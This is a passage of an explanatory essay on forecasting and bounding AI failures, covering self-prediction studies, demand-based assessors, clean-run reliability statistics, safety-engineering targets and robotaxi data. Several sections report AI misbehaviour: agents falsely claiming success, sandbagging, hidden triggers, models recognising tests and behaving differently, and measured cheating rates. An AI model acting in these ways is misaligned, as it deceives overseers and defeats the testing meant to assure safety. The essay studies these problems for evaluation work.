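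Such failures are even harder to find when a model's answers vary randomly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can refuse a harmful request when a tester sends it once but comply on one of thousands of repetitions. The ranking of models by safety could also change with the number of repetitions. The paper points out that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer will give one a day, on average, if it receives a million queries a day.

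Developers may be able to make rare failures more predictable without making the model worse. Schwarzer and Niekum score each test prompt by how close the model came to failing, then extrapolate from the highest scores to estimate how bad the worst case in use will be. On toxic prompts from real users, this estimate was too low for all 11 language models they tried. They then trained models to make the estimate accurate. In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the estimate's average squared error by a factor of about 60. Training that only reduced the risk cut the error by a factor of less than 6 and changed the model's responses to ordinary prompts far more.

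In a second experiment, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding traps. The error fell by a factor of 14, and the agent also got better at its task. Training for performance alone reduced the error by a similar amount, which suggests that accuracy and predictability sometimes improve together anyway. These are small, artificial tasks, and the largest language model that Schwarzer and Niekum trained had 8 billion parameters. Their forecast also predicts only how severe the worst failure will be, so a supervisor still does not know which prompt will cause it.

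## Can a model predict its own failures, or those of another model?

A forecast of failure can come from the system itself or from an assessor trained on past results. A forecast made before the system runs lets the user withhold the task or give it to someone else, while a check made afterwards can use the finished answer. The PredictaBoard assessors described earlier forecast failure before the model answers, whereas Rabanser and colleagues asked agents for their confidence after they had finished.

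### Forecasts before the work begins

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, gave 1,140 short Python programming tasks to models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families. Each model estimated its chance of solving each task in one attempt, and separately tried to solve it. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning so that a model could not solve the task first and then report the result as a forecast.

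Every model overestimated its success rate, but most could tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling them apart. The Claude family was a partial exception. Its stronger models were less overconfident and apparently better at separating the two kinds of task, though most Claude models were still worse at this than several Llama and GPT models.

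In a second experiment, the researchers offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. A correct program earned $1, a wrong one cost $1, and the model could decline. The model could solve half of the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the ones it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. Before each decision, the model saw the results of its earlier contracts. Over 512 sequences, GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned about nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts and made a growing profit, although it got no better at telling which tasks it could solve.

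Suppose, for example, that a model predicts a 90% chance of success on every task it can solve and 70% on every task it can't. If it accepts every contract above 50%, it accepts them all and earns nothing, but if it accepts only those above 80%, it earns the maximum with the same forecasts. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their stated probabilities, so the losses came mainly from inflated probabilities.

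A developer can also correct overconfidence by adjusting the stated probabilities. If only 60% of the tasks rated 90% likely to succeed do so, the developer can replace 90% with 60%. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends such recalibration because it found that agents' stated confidence helps to rank cases but is too high to use as a probability. Recalibration can't distinguish a model's successes from its failures when the model gives both the same confidence.

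The contracts were probably easier to judge than ordinary work because the researchers left out borderline tasks, drawing the contracts from 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all had failed.

### Forecasts while the work is under way

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models get better at predicting their own success as they work on a task. They gave ten models 499 software-repair tasks, with up to 70 actions for each, and asked for a new estimate after every action. Only four of the ten were significantly better at distinguishing their successes from their failures after submitting their work than after the first action. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve, which at first helped separate these from the tasks they would fail, but then it gradually rose on the latter too.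 Models trained to reason at length did no better than the others.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 100 harder repair tasks. A separate agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success, either from the task alone or after reading the finished repair.

| Model | Actual success rate | Average estimate after the work | Discrimination before the work | Discrimination after the work |
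|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the repair did not improve the estimates and may have made them slightly worse. The differences are too small to be certain with 100 tasks, but their direction is the same for all three models. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible repair distracts the model from what makes the task hard. In one case, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because the task depended on knowing the exact name of a browser setting. After reading the repair, it estimated 82%, but the repair failed.

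Estimates made partway through were no more useful. Confidence fell during 71% of GPT's tasks and 97% of Claude's, but it fell by about as much on successes as on failures. *Last Step Matters* (2026), a study of agents that search for information over many steps, offers a possible reason. Agents often abandon one line of search for another, so low confidence halfway through may apply to an approach the agent is about to drop.

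### Checks after the answer

Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs before estimating a repair's chance of success reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. In one of Kaddour and colleagues' examples, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line repair an 85% chance. The bug-hunting reviewer found that another part of the program would still leave out the new information and gave the repair a 25% chance, and it did fail. For GPT, however, the instruction lowered estimates for good and bad repairs by about the same amount, and simple recalibration did this far better. For Gemini and Claude, the instruction lowered estimates more for bad repairs, though the difference could be due to chance. The extra checking raised the cost per task from $0.23 to $0.52.

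A second prediction from another company's model may add little. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of these shared predictions were correct.

Agents also report success when they have failed. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 runs in which agents dealt with simulated customers. In most settings, agents claimed success in 45% to 48% of their failures. Language models asked to spot these false claims never scored above 0.65 for discrimination, across five models and five sets of instructions, because they relied on signs such as a confident closing message. A simple program trained on the words in past runs scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. On a second set of runs, in which agents operated apps, the language models scored 0.54 and the simple program scored 0.95.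 A simple program with relevant records can therefore be a much better check than a powerful model without them.

### Rating tasks on general scales

An assessor that learns from the text of questions may learn only that a model does well on certain topics. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* describes a method that instead rates what each question demands:

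1. The researchers wrote 18 scales, running from 0 to 5 and above. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it contains.
2. A language model used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 existing tests. For example, a puzzle about where someone will look for a marble that was moved behind her back may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for arithmetic.
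3. The model under study answered the questions. For each scale, the researchers plotted its success rate at each level, using only questions whose other demands were no higher than that level. The level at which a fitted curve gives a 50% chance of success is the model's ability on that scale.
4. To make a forecast, a user rates the new question on the same scales and compares its demands with the model's abilities.

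Suppose a model has an ability of 4 in logic and 2 in social science. It will probably fail a question that demands 1 in logic and 4 in social science, and the user can see that it lacks the knowledge. Comparing abilities with demands is only a rough guide, because a model with an ability of 4 answers about half of the questions at level 4 correctly.

To estimate exact probabilities, the researchers used a random forest, which combines many simple decision trees. They trained it on the 18 ratings, a further rating of how hard the answer is to guess, and one model's record of successes and failures. They compared it with an assessor that used embeddings of the question and with a language model trained further on the question text. The table shows discrimination averaged over 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

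| Questions being predicted | General scales | Embeddings | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tasks as in training | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| New tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| Tests left out of training entirely | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

On familiar tasks, the scales were no better than the trained language model. They outperformed it under distribution shift, where the embeddings did worse than guessing. The scales also stayed better calibrated. On the tests left out of training, their average gap between forecast and success rate was 0.037, compared with 0.121 for the trained language model.

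The scales still lost accuracy, especially for reasoning models. Discrimination for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on the left-out tests. The researchers attribute the drop to gaps in the range of questions and a shortage of very hard ones, and propose a further scale for questions above level 5. The shortage matters more for today's models, which are much stronger than o1.

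*Nature* has since published a later version. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an account of the method, reports that forecasts for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B were about 88% accurate. In the 2025 version, these models answered 71% and 68% of the questions correctly. If the mix of questions was similar, always predicting success would have been about 70% accurate, so the forecasts were better by about 18 percentage points.

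### Predicting a new model from 100 questions

Each of these random forests needs thousands of results from the model it predicts, and developers replace their models every few months. Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, reduced the testing by reusing the results of older models:

1. Collect the results of many older models on a large set of questions.
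2. Choose about 100 of these as reference questions.
3. Train one assessor for all the older models. For each model and question, it receives the features of the question and the model's pattern of right and wrong answers on the reference questions, and predicts whether the model will succeed.
4. Give the new model only the 100 reference questions, and put its pattern of answers into the assessor.

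The method predicts where a new model will fail from its answers to 100 questions and the records of how earlier models performed. The researchers tested it on GPT-4 models using records from earlier OpenAI models, and on Claude and Llama models using records from other companies' models. On familiar kinds of questions, its predictions were only slightly worse than those of an assessor trained on the new model's answers to thousands of questions. Choosing the 100 questions at random worked about as well as more elaborate methods.

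The method became unreliable when the researchers held back a whole type of question, such as causal reasoning, and then tried to predict results on it. Discrimination usually fell, sometimes almost to chance, and simpler assessors sometimes did better. Testing the new model on more of the old questions did not solve the problem, since the assessors trained on thousands of its answers also did poorly on some of the held-back types.

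Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest two explanations. Embeddings may fail to capture what makes a question hard, or language models may be inherently difficult to predict on new kinds of questions. The later results from general scales support the first explanation, at least in part, because demand ratings kept much of their predictive power where embeddings lost all of theirs. The two studies used different embeddings, models and questions, so the comparison is indirect.

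### Predicting success without any right answers

All these assessors need questions that somebody has already marked. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of success that a user could check without knowing the correct answers. They gave rows from 31 data tables to four language models and asked for probabilities, such as the chance that a person with certain survey answers has diabetes. They also asked the models to predict other columns, which brought the total to 316 tasks.

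Success on one task poorly predicted success on another, even within the same table. For GPT-4o-mini, differences between tables explained only 19% of the variation in discrimination. When the researchers described a task and asked each model how well it would do, the smaller models' predictions were unrelated to their results, and GPT-4o's were only moderately informative.

The spread of the model's predictions was more useful. A model that gives nearly everyone a 30% chance of diabetes can't separate the sick from the healthy very well. The spread explained about 60% of the variation in discrimination across the 31 main tasks for GPT-4o, and 27% for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o-mini's average discrimination was 0.72 over all tasks, but 0.84 on those where its predictions had a standard deviation of at least 0.4.

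A wide spread doesn't guarantee success, because a model can confidently sort people by something irrelevant. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend using the spread to screen out unpromising tasks, then testing the predictions against real outcomes before relying on them for important decisions.

### Hard tasks and bad runs

An agent may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. A supervisor deciding whether to stop it needs to know whether the current attempt is going wrong, but most published tests of failure predictors don't measure how well the predictors can detect this.

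*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that attempted two software repairs ten times each, completing one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every attempt at the first repair a 10% risk of failure, and every attempt at the second a 90% risk, scores 0.90 for discrimination over all 20 attempts. But because it gives the same risk to every attempt at the same repair, it can't predict which of those attempts will fail.

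Reported scores for recent predictors range from 0.85 to 0.94, but these could come largely from recognising hard tasks. In the data that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed, more than 99.93% of the success–failure pairs behind such scores compared different tasks or different models. When they compared attempts by the same model at the same task, predictors that used the early steps scored only 0.50 to 0.55. Using the model's internal activity did not help much. Prediction sometimes improved later in the attempt. For agents using Llama-3 models, the score rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty, but for an agent using a Qwen model it stayed at chance.

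Task difficulty is much easier to predict. According to Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, the method in *Agent psychometrics* (2026) reached 0.841 on unseen repair tasks, and 0.786 using only the problem description. Al Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, also found that fixed features of a task predict success, but some of these features come from the correct repair, which isn't available until the problem is solved.

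The two kinds of forecast suit different decisions. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed computing budget and counted how many tasks the agent solved. Choosing tasks by their expected difficulty and computing use worked better than stopping unpromising runs. Stopping runs early helped only when the score for discriminating between successful and failed runs of the same task reached about 0.84 to 0.93.

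A supervisor trying to prevent harm could accept a weaker warning than this, since interrupting a good run may do far less damage than letting a bad one continue. But at 0.50 to 0.55, the supervisor would be stopping runs almost at random.

These studies mostly predict whether an agent will complete its task, not whether it will behave safely. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post by one of the researchers behind the general scales, proposes extending the scales to cover what a model tends to do (its propensities) as well as what it is able to do.

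### Can a machine's warning replace human foresight?

Suppose an agent will complete 700 of 1,000 tasks. An assessor correctly flags 240 of the 300 tasks that the agent will fail, and wrongly flags 140 of the 700 that it will complete. That leaves 620 unflagged tasks, of which the agent will complete 560, or 90%. A user who knew only the 70% average can now delegate those 620 tasks with much more confidence and handle the other 380 differently, without understanding either the agent or the assessor.

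In this sense the forecast restores human anticipation, but the user can foresee only whether the system is likely to fail, not how. Someone who learns that an airline booking will probably go wrong still doesn't know whether to look for a wrong date or a wrong passenger.

A forecast that comes with a reason is more useful to the user than an equally accurate but bare probability calculated from embeddings. If the general scales show that a question needs more specialist knowledge than the model has, the user can check whether that seems right and be wary of similar questions later.

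The user must also trust the assessor, which can fail without any visible sign. If the tasks change so much that the assessor gives warnings on half of the successes and half of the failures, the agent will complete only 70% of the tasks that carry no warning, but the user may still believe the figure is 90%. The user therefore has to anticipate the assessor's failures. This is usually easier than anticipating the agent's, because an assessor does one narrow job and a tester can compare its warnings with what happened. But the user's ability to anticipate failures then depends on a statistical criterion that someone has to keep checking.

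Relying on a model's forecast of its own success means trusting the system that might fail. Better self-prediction could also make a model more dangerous. Barkan and colleagues point out that an agent that can predict its own failures has more potential for misuse in a cyberattack, where a failed step can lead to detection. A model hiding its abilities by aiming for a particular low test score would also need to predict which questions it could answer. A separate assessor can warn the user without improving the agent's self-prediction, provided the agent has no access to the forecasts.

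## How much can testing assure about behaviour nobody can foresee?

A tester can set an upper limit on a system's failure rate without predicting any of its outputs, by ruling out rates that would make the test results very unlikely. This works well for failures that happen once in a hundred or a thousand cases, but much rarer failures require an enormous number of tests. The limit also always depends on how closely the tests resemble real use.

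### A clean run of tests

Suppose a system fails independently in a share *p* of cases. The chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A system that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing 100 tests, so 100 clean tests are weak evidence that a system fails less often than that. The same system has slightly less than a 5% chance of passing 299 tests.

The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

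(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After more than a few dozen tests with no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is very close to 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of tests, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A bound of one in a thousand requires 2,995 tests without a failure, and a bound of one in a million requires about three million.

The 95% means a system that fails more often than the limit would get through the whole run without a failure less than 5% of the time. The chance that a system with a clean run is below the limit also depends on how likely the system was to be above it before testing, so that chance isn't necessarily 95%.

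Failures during the run raise the limit.

| Failures in *n* tests | 95% upper limit | Tests needed to support one in a thousand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 2,995 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | about 6,290 |
| 3 | 7.8/*n* | about 7,750 |

A tester who sees one failure in 2,995 tests can claim only that the failure rate is below about 1.6 in a thousand. Extending the run to 4,740 tests after seeing that failure gives the system a second chance to pass, so a system with a true failure rate of one in a thousand would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. The tester should therefore choose the number of tests and the permitted number of failures before starting.

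At ten million uses a day, a failure rate of one in a million means ten failures a day. A developer who wants the same 95% assurance of no more than one failure a day on average needs about 30 million clean tests, or three days' worth of use. At any scale, a tester who wants to show that a system will average no more than one failure over some period needs about three times as many clean tests as there will be uses in that period.

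### Targets beyond the reach of testing

Safety engineers faced this problem decades before language models existed. Aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that this target is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. They also note that the target did not cover software faults.

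IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). At the highest, SIL 4, an emergency system that acts only on demand must fail dangerously on fewer than one demand in 10,000, and a system that runs continuously must fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours. Rabanser and colleagues give one in 100,000 for SIL 4, the strict end of the range for systems that act on demand. The table shows how much testing without failures is needed to support these and other targets with 95% confidence.

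| Target | Clean testing needed |
|---|---|
| SIL 4, on demand: 1 failure in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands |
| Protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear plant: 1 in 10 million demands | 30 million demands |
| Protection system of the proposed UK EPR reactor: 1 in a billion demands | 3 billion demands |
| SIL 4, continuous: 1 in 100 million hours | 34,000 years |
| Airliner: 1 in a billion hours | 340,000 years |
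| Safety processor for urban trains: 1 in a trillion hours | 340 million years |

The nuclear figures come from Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate reliability at the most extreme levels.

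Running many copies at once shortens the wait for a failure, though not by enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A tester running one copy would expect to wait about 1.1 million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies, the expected wait for the first failure would still be 114 years.

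Faults that cause frequent failures appear first, so developers who fix each fault as it appears take longer to find each later one, and fixing it improves the system less. Butler and Finelli projected the improvement forward for a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after one repair to 0.08% after six. If the trend continued, the program would reach the flight target after 23 repairs, but the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

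Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs. Their flight system handled ten inputs a second, so it had far more chances to fail in a billion hours than a system that receives one input a day. If each test takes a tenth of a second, about 16 months of testing would be enough to expect a failure of the daily system at the same target rate. For a system that receives one input a month, 16 days would be enough. Many uses of AI are closer to these cases than to flight control. But Butler and Finelli warn that slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and that someone also has to judge whether each answer is right.

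Checking the results of tests has become harder than running them. By 2011, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts are then whether the simulation is faithful and whether the checker can recognise a failure. If a checker misses half of all failures, a clean run of *n* tests supports an upper limit of only 6/*n* on the failure rate. If it can't recognise a certain kind of failure, no number of clean tests can support a limit on how often that kind happens.

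Another old idea is to combine two systems so that an accident requires both to fail. If each fails once in a thousand cases and their failures are unrelated, both will fail together once in a million. In practice, the same inputs tend to be hard for different systems. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each system independently fails on a tenth of the hard ones and on none of the others. Each still fails once in a thousand cases, but they fail together once in 10,000 rather than once in a million. Littlewood and Strigini report that experiments with separately written programs found a real gain in reliability, but much less than independent failures would have produced.

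### How many miles would show that a car is safe?

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars. In the United States in 2013, about 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles of driving. Under the clean-run formula, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

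A real fleet will have some deaths, and the questions people most want answered take longer to settle. If the cars' true death rate were 20% below the human one, a test would need about 5 billion miles to have a 50% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Raising that chance to 80% takes 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. More common outcomes take far less driving to test. Fewer than 4 million miles without a reported injury would show that the rate of such injuries is no higher than for human drivers.

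The software researcher Derek Jones called the timescale silly, because nothing limits the fleet to 100 cars. He calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover 8.8 billion miles, another of RAND's figures, in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, replies that RAND was asking what can justify putting a car into mass use. A larger fleet can show only whether a car already in mass use has turned out to be safe.

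Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271 million miles without a driver by September 2026, according to Loupia (2026) in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, which is almost exactly RAND's minimum. Even if nobody had died in those miles, the record would barely show that the cars' death rate was no higher than RAND's human benchmark.

The evidence is much stronger for less extreme outcomes. Waymo (2026) reports 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries over its first 220 million miles than human drivers would have had, an estimated reduction of 47 crashes. This implies about three such crashes, compared with about 50 for human drivers. The upper limit for three observed failures is 7.8, which is less than a sixth of 50. But in Atlanta, Waymo had no such crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 1.2. Human drivers would also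 have had a 30% chance of having none, so the Atlanta result is very weak evidence that Waymo is safer there.

Waymo had none of this crash data when it had to decide whether to launch. It describes the data as retrospective validation and uses a separate evaluation to judge whether its cars are ready.

### What earlier evidence can add

Engineers usually know something about a system before testing it, such as how its makers designed it and how similar systems have behaved. Bayesian statistics combines this knowledge with test results. The engineer assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates (the *prior*), then updates them as results arrive.

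Littlewood and Strigini worked out what happens after a system has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. In a simple version of their model, the engineer expresses the prior as a median time to failure of *b* hours, meaning an even chance that the system will last longer than that. After the clean run, the median becomes

*b* + *t*₀

An engineer with no prior knowledge has a *b* of 0, so after 1,000 hours without a failure there is an even chance that the system will fail within the next 1,000. To conclude from a test of that length that the median time to failure is a million hours, the engineer must have believed before the test that it was 999,000 hours, so nearly all the confidence comes from the prior.

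Another kind of prior can let the same tests support a much stronger conclusion. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 90% chance that a system is free of a certain fault, and a 10% chance that it has the fault and fails once in 10,000 uses. After 30,000 clean tests, the probability that the system is fault-free rises to over 99%. The clean-run formula alone would have supported only the claim that the failure rate is below one in 10,000.

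The gain depends on assuming that the system either has no fault or fails once in 10,000 uses, with nothing in between. If the fault would instead cause one failure in ten million uses, the same 30,000 tests raise the probability of no fault from 90% to only 90.03%. The engineer also needs grounds for the initial 90%. For a short program, these might come from a mathematical proof and the record of many similar programs. For a neural network that accepts any text, it is hard to see what would justify a high probability that it can never give a harmful answer.

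A development method's good record gives less assurance about its next product than people may expect. If the method has produced a reliable enough system in all of *n* projects, and the engineer began with no opinion about the method, the probability that the next project will also succeed is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, this is 92%. The calculation assumes that the new project is like the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no good measure of similarity for software.

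Strigini considers the Bayesian approach more realistic than RAND's, since nobody would put a car on the road without reasons to think it safe. But he finds that confidence after a period of safe driving still depends heavily on how much confidence engineers could justify beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini reject the fixed numerical limits that others have attributed to them. What testing can support depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly collect.

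### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

The clean-run formula records only whether each test passed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead extrapolate from how close each request came to producing a bad answer, as Schwarzer and Niekum later did. To predict failures in a much larger number of requests, Jones and colleagues take four steps:

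1. For each test request, estimate the probability that the model will give the harmful answer. The tester can send the request many times and count, or calculate the probability of a particular answer directly from the model's token probabilities.
2. Convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten requests with the highest scores, and fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the share of requests that reach it.
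4. Extend the line to the share that matters in use, such as one request in 100,000.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the riskiest 1% each have at least a 1 in 10⁶ chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the riskiest 0.1% each have at least a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, which is two thirds of its earlier value. The straight line implies that each further tenfold increase in requests will multiply the exponent by two thirds again, giving 2.67 at 10,000 requests and 1.78 at 100,000. The riskiest request in 100,000 should therefore have about a 1 in 60 chance of producing a dangerous answer, although the tester may never have seen such an answer.

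Jones and colleagues tested their method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast how dangerous the worst one would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been much larger. Fitting a standard bell curve to all the scores did worse, with an average error of a factor of about 250. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they give developers false confidence, and the bell curve underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their method.

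In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers counted harmful answers from repeated sampling instead of calculating the probability of one exact sentence. Their forecast of the highest probability was off by about 17 percentage points on average. In another, they gave a model different standing instructions, such as acting as a health assistant, and predicted the highest probability that it would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions. The average error was 5 points overall, but 14 points on the questions where a developer most needs a forecast, those where no test instruction had made the bad answer the more likely one.

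Harm can also become likely when no single request is especially risky. If each of 100,000 requests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk, and when they started from 1,000 requests, their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

Unlike the clean-run formula, these forecasts have no proven limit on their error. They are based on only ten requests and assume that the pattern among the worst test cases continues into much rarer ones. A model with a hidden trigger, which behaves badly only when a request contains one particular phrase, might show no sign of this in any other request. The experiments also covered at most a thousandfold increase, while a popular model may receive billions of requests. Schwarzer and Niekum's underestimates for real users' toxic prompts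 show that such extrapolation can be wrong.

Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the measurements after release. A developer could then see the highest probabilities rising and estimate how much longer the model can run at low risk.

### Independent cases

Three thousand tests may provide much less information if many of them are related. Suppose a tester writes 100 questions and rewords each one 30 times, and the system fails on either every wording of a question or none. The tester then has only 100 independent cases. If the system passes them all, the upper limit on its failure rate is 3%, rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 independent cases would give. The tester can avoid this error by drawing cases at random from real use, or by counting groups of related cases instead of single ones.

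Many failures can also happen at once, because every copy of a model has the same weaknesses. A system with ten million daily uses and an average failure rate of one in a million could fail ten times every day, or 3,650 times on the one day of the year when an unusual input becomes common. In the second case, a test on any other day would probably find nothing. Spreading tests over time helps, but testers can't sample an event that hasn't happened yet.

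### Test cases like those in use

The upper limit applies only to the kinds of cases in the test. Suppose a system passes 2,995 tests, which gives an upper limit of 0.1% on its failure rate, but 1% of the cases in use are of a kind the tests never included. In the worst case, it fails on all of these and on 0.1% of the rest, so its overall failure rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the limit. A small distribution shift can matter more when the test result is better, because the limit is lower.

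Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about ordinary software, observing that an operating system can be far more reliable at some sites than at others. The safety of driverless cars also varies by place. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, a study of 50 million driverless miles by the American insurers' road-safety institute (IIHS), found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts consider the company's data limited because the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The safety record is therefore little evidence of how safe the cars would be on country lanes.

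Restricting the system to such conditions is also one of the best ways to address the problem, because it makes use resemble the test. A tester who knows which kinds of cases matter can also calculate a separate limit on the failure rate for each, though supporting a limit of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 failure-free tests per kind. For language models, Jones and colleagues suggest using past requests or a small trial release. They acknowledge that this can't capture later changes, and that people may start using a model for new purposes because of what it can do. Coverage guarantees, discussed in the next section, face a similar difficulty.

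### An unchanged system

A test result applies only to the version tested. Developers who repair a fault may introduce another, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no upper limit on how much worse a bad repair can make a system. The only direct way to regain confidence is another long run without failures. Rerunning the old tests is not enough, because the developers have just changed the system to pass them.

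If developers had to start testing from nothing after every update, they could never build up a long record. Engineers in other fields change one part at a time, so most of the old evidence still applies. This is harder with a neural network, because further training can change its behaviour on tasks the developers did not mean to affect. Strigini says that he and his colleagues have since extended the Bayesian method to allow for changes in a car or its use, but that strong claims remain hard to prove.

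Waymo reports that its results held up after it enlarged its service area and began driving to airports. This is some evidence that a good record can continue when conditions change, but it became available only after the cars had driven in those places.

### No adversary

Random testing measures how often people will run into a failure by accident. An attacker looks for failures and can use one as often as they like. A model that gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in a million might pass a long test, yet give that answer every time to anyone who knows the prompt.

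The clean-run formula also gives an attacker's chance of success over repeated attempts. If a request succeeds once in a thousand attempts, someone who sends it 2,995 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer can respond by limiting repeated attempts, so that an attacker can't make thousands of them unnoticed.

Testers can also search for failures the way an attacker would. Jones and colleagues note that this may turn up failures so rare that nobody would ever meet them, and may miss real ones because the tester searched in the wrong place. A search that finds no failures therefore doesn't put an upper limit on the failure rate. Their forecasts cover attackers who send many prepared requests, but not those who learn from each refusal.

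### The same behaviour in tests and in use

Every calculation so far assumes that the system behaves the same way in a test as it would outside one, but a model that can recognise tests might not. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports increased signs that the model recognised when it was being evaluated.

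A model may recognise a test and still behave as it would in use. But if it recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those, only about 300 of 2,995 clean tests are evidence of how it behaves in use, and the upper limit on its rate of bad behaviour rises from 0.1% to 1%. If it recognises every test and always behaves well in them, even a million clean tests set no upper limit.

More realistic tests, such as replays of real requests, reduce the problem. Testers can also compare a model's results on tests it seems to recognise with its results on others, though it may recognise a test without showing it. Checking a random sample of the model's real work gives the most direct evidence, but testers need a way to recognise failures in ordinary use, and the checks come too late to prevent the earliest ones.

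### Reading a measured cheating rate

In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), the security startup Gray Swan published how often AI agents cheated on tasks across 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates show that all five agents sometimes cheat, although one confirmed case for each would have been enough to show that. They also support a broad ranking. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be due to chance, so someone whose tasks resemble the scenarios has good reason to prefer GPT-6.2 Astra to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The gap between 4.1% and 8.0% is less reliable because a different choice of scenarios might reverse it.

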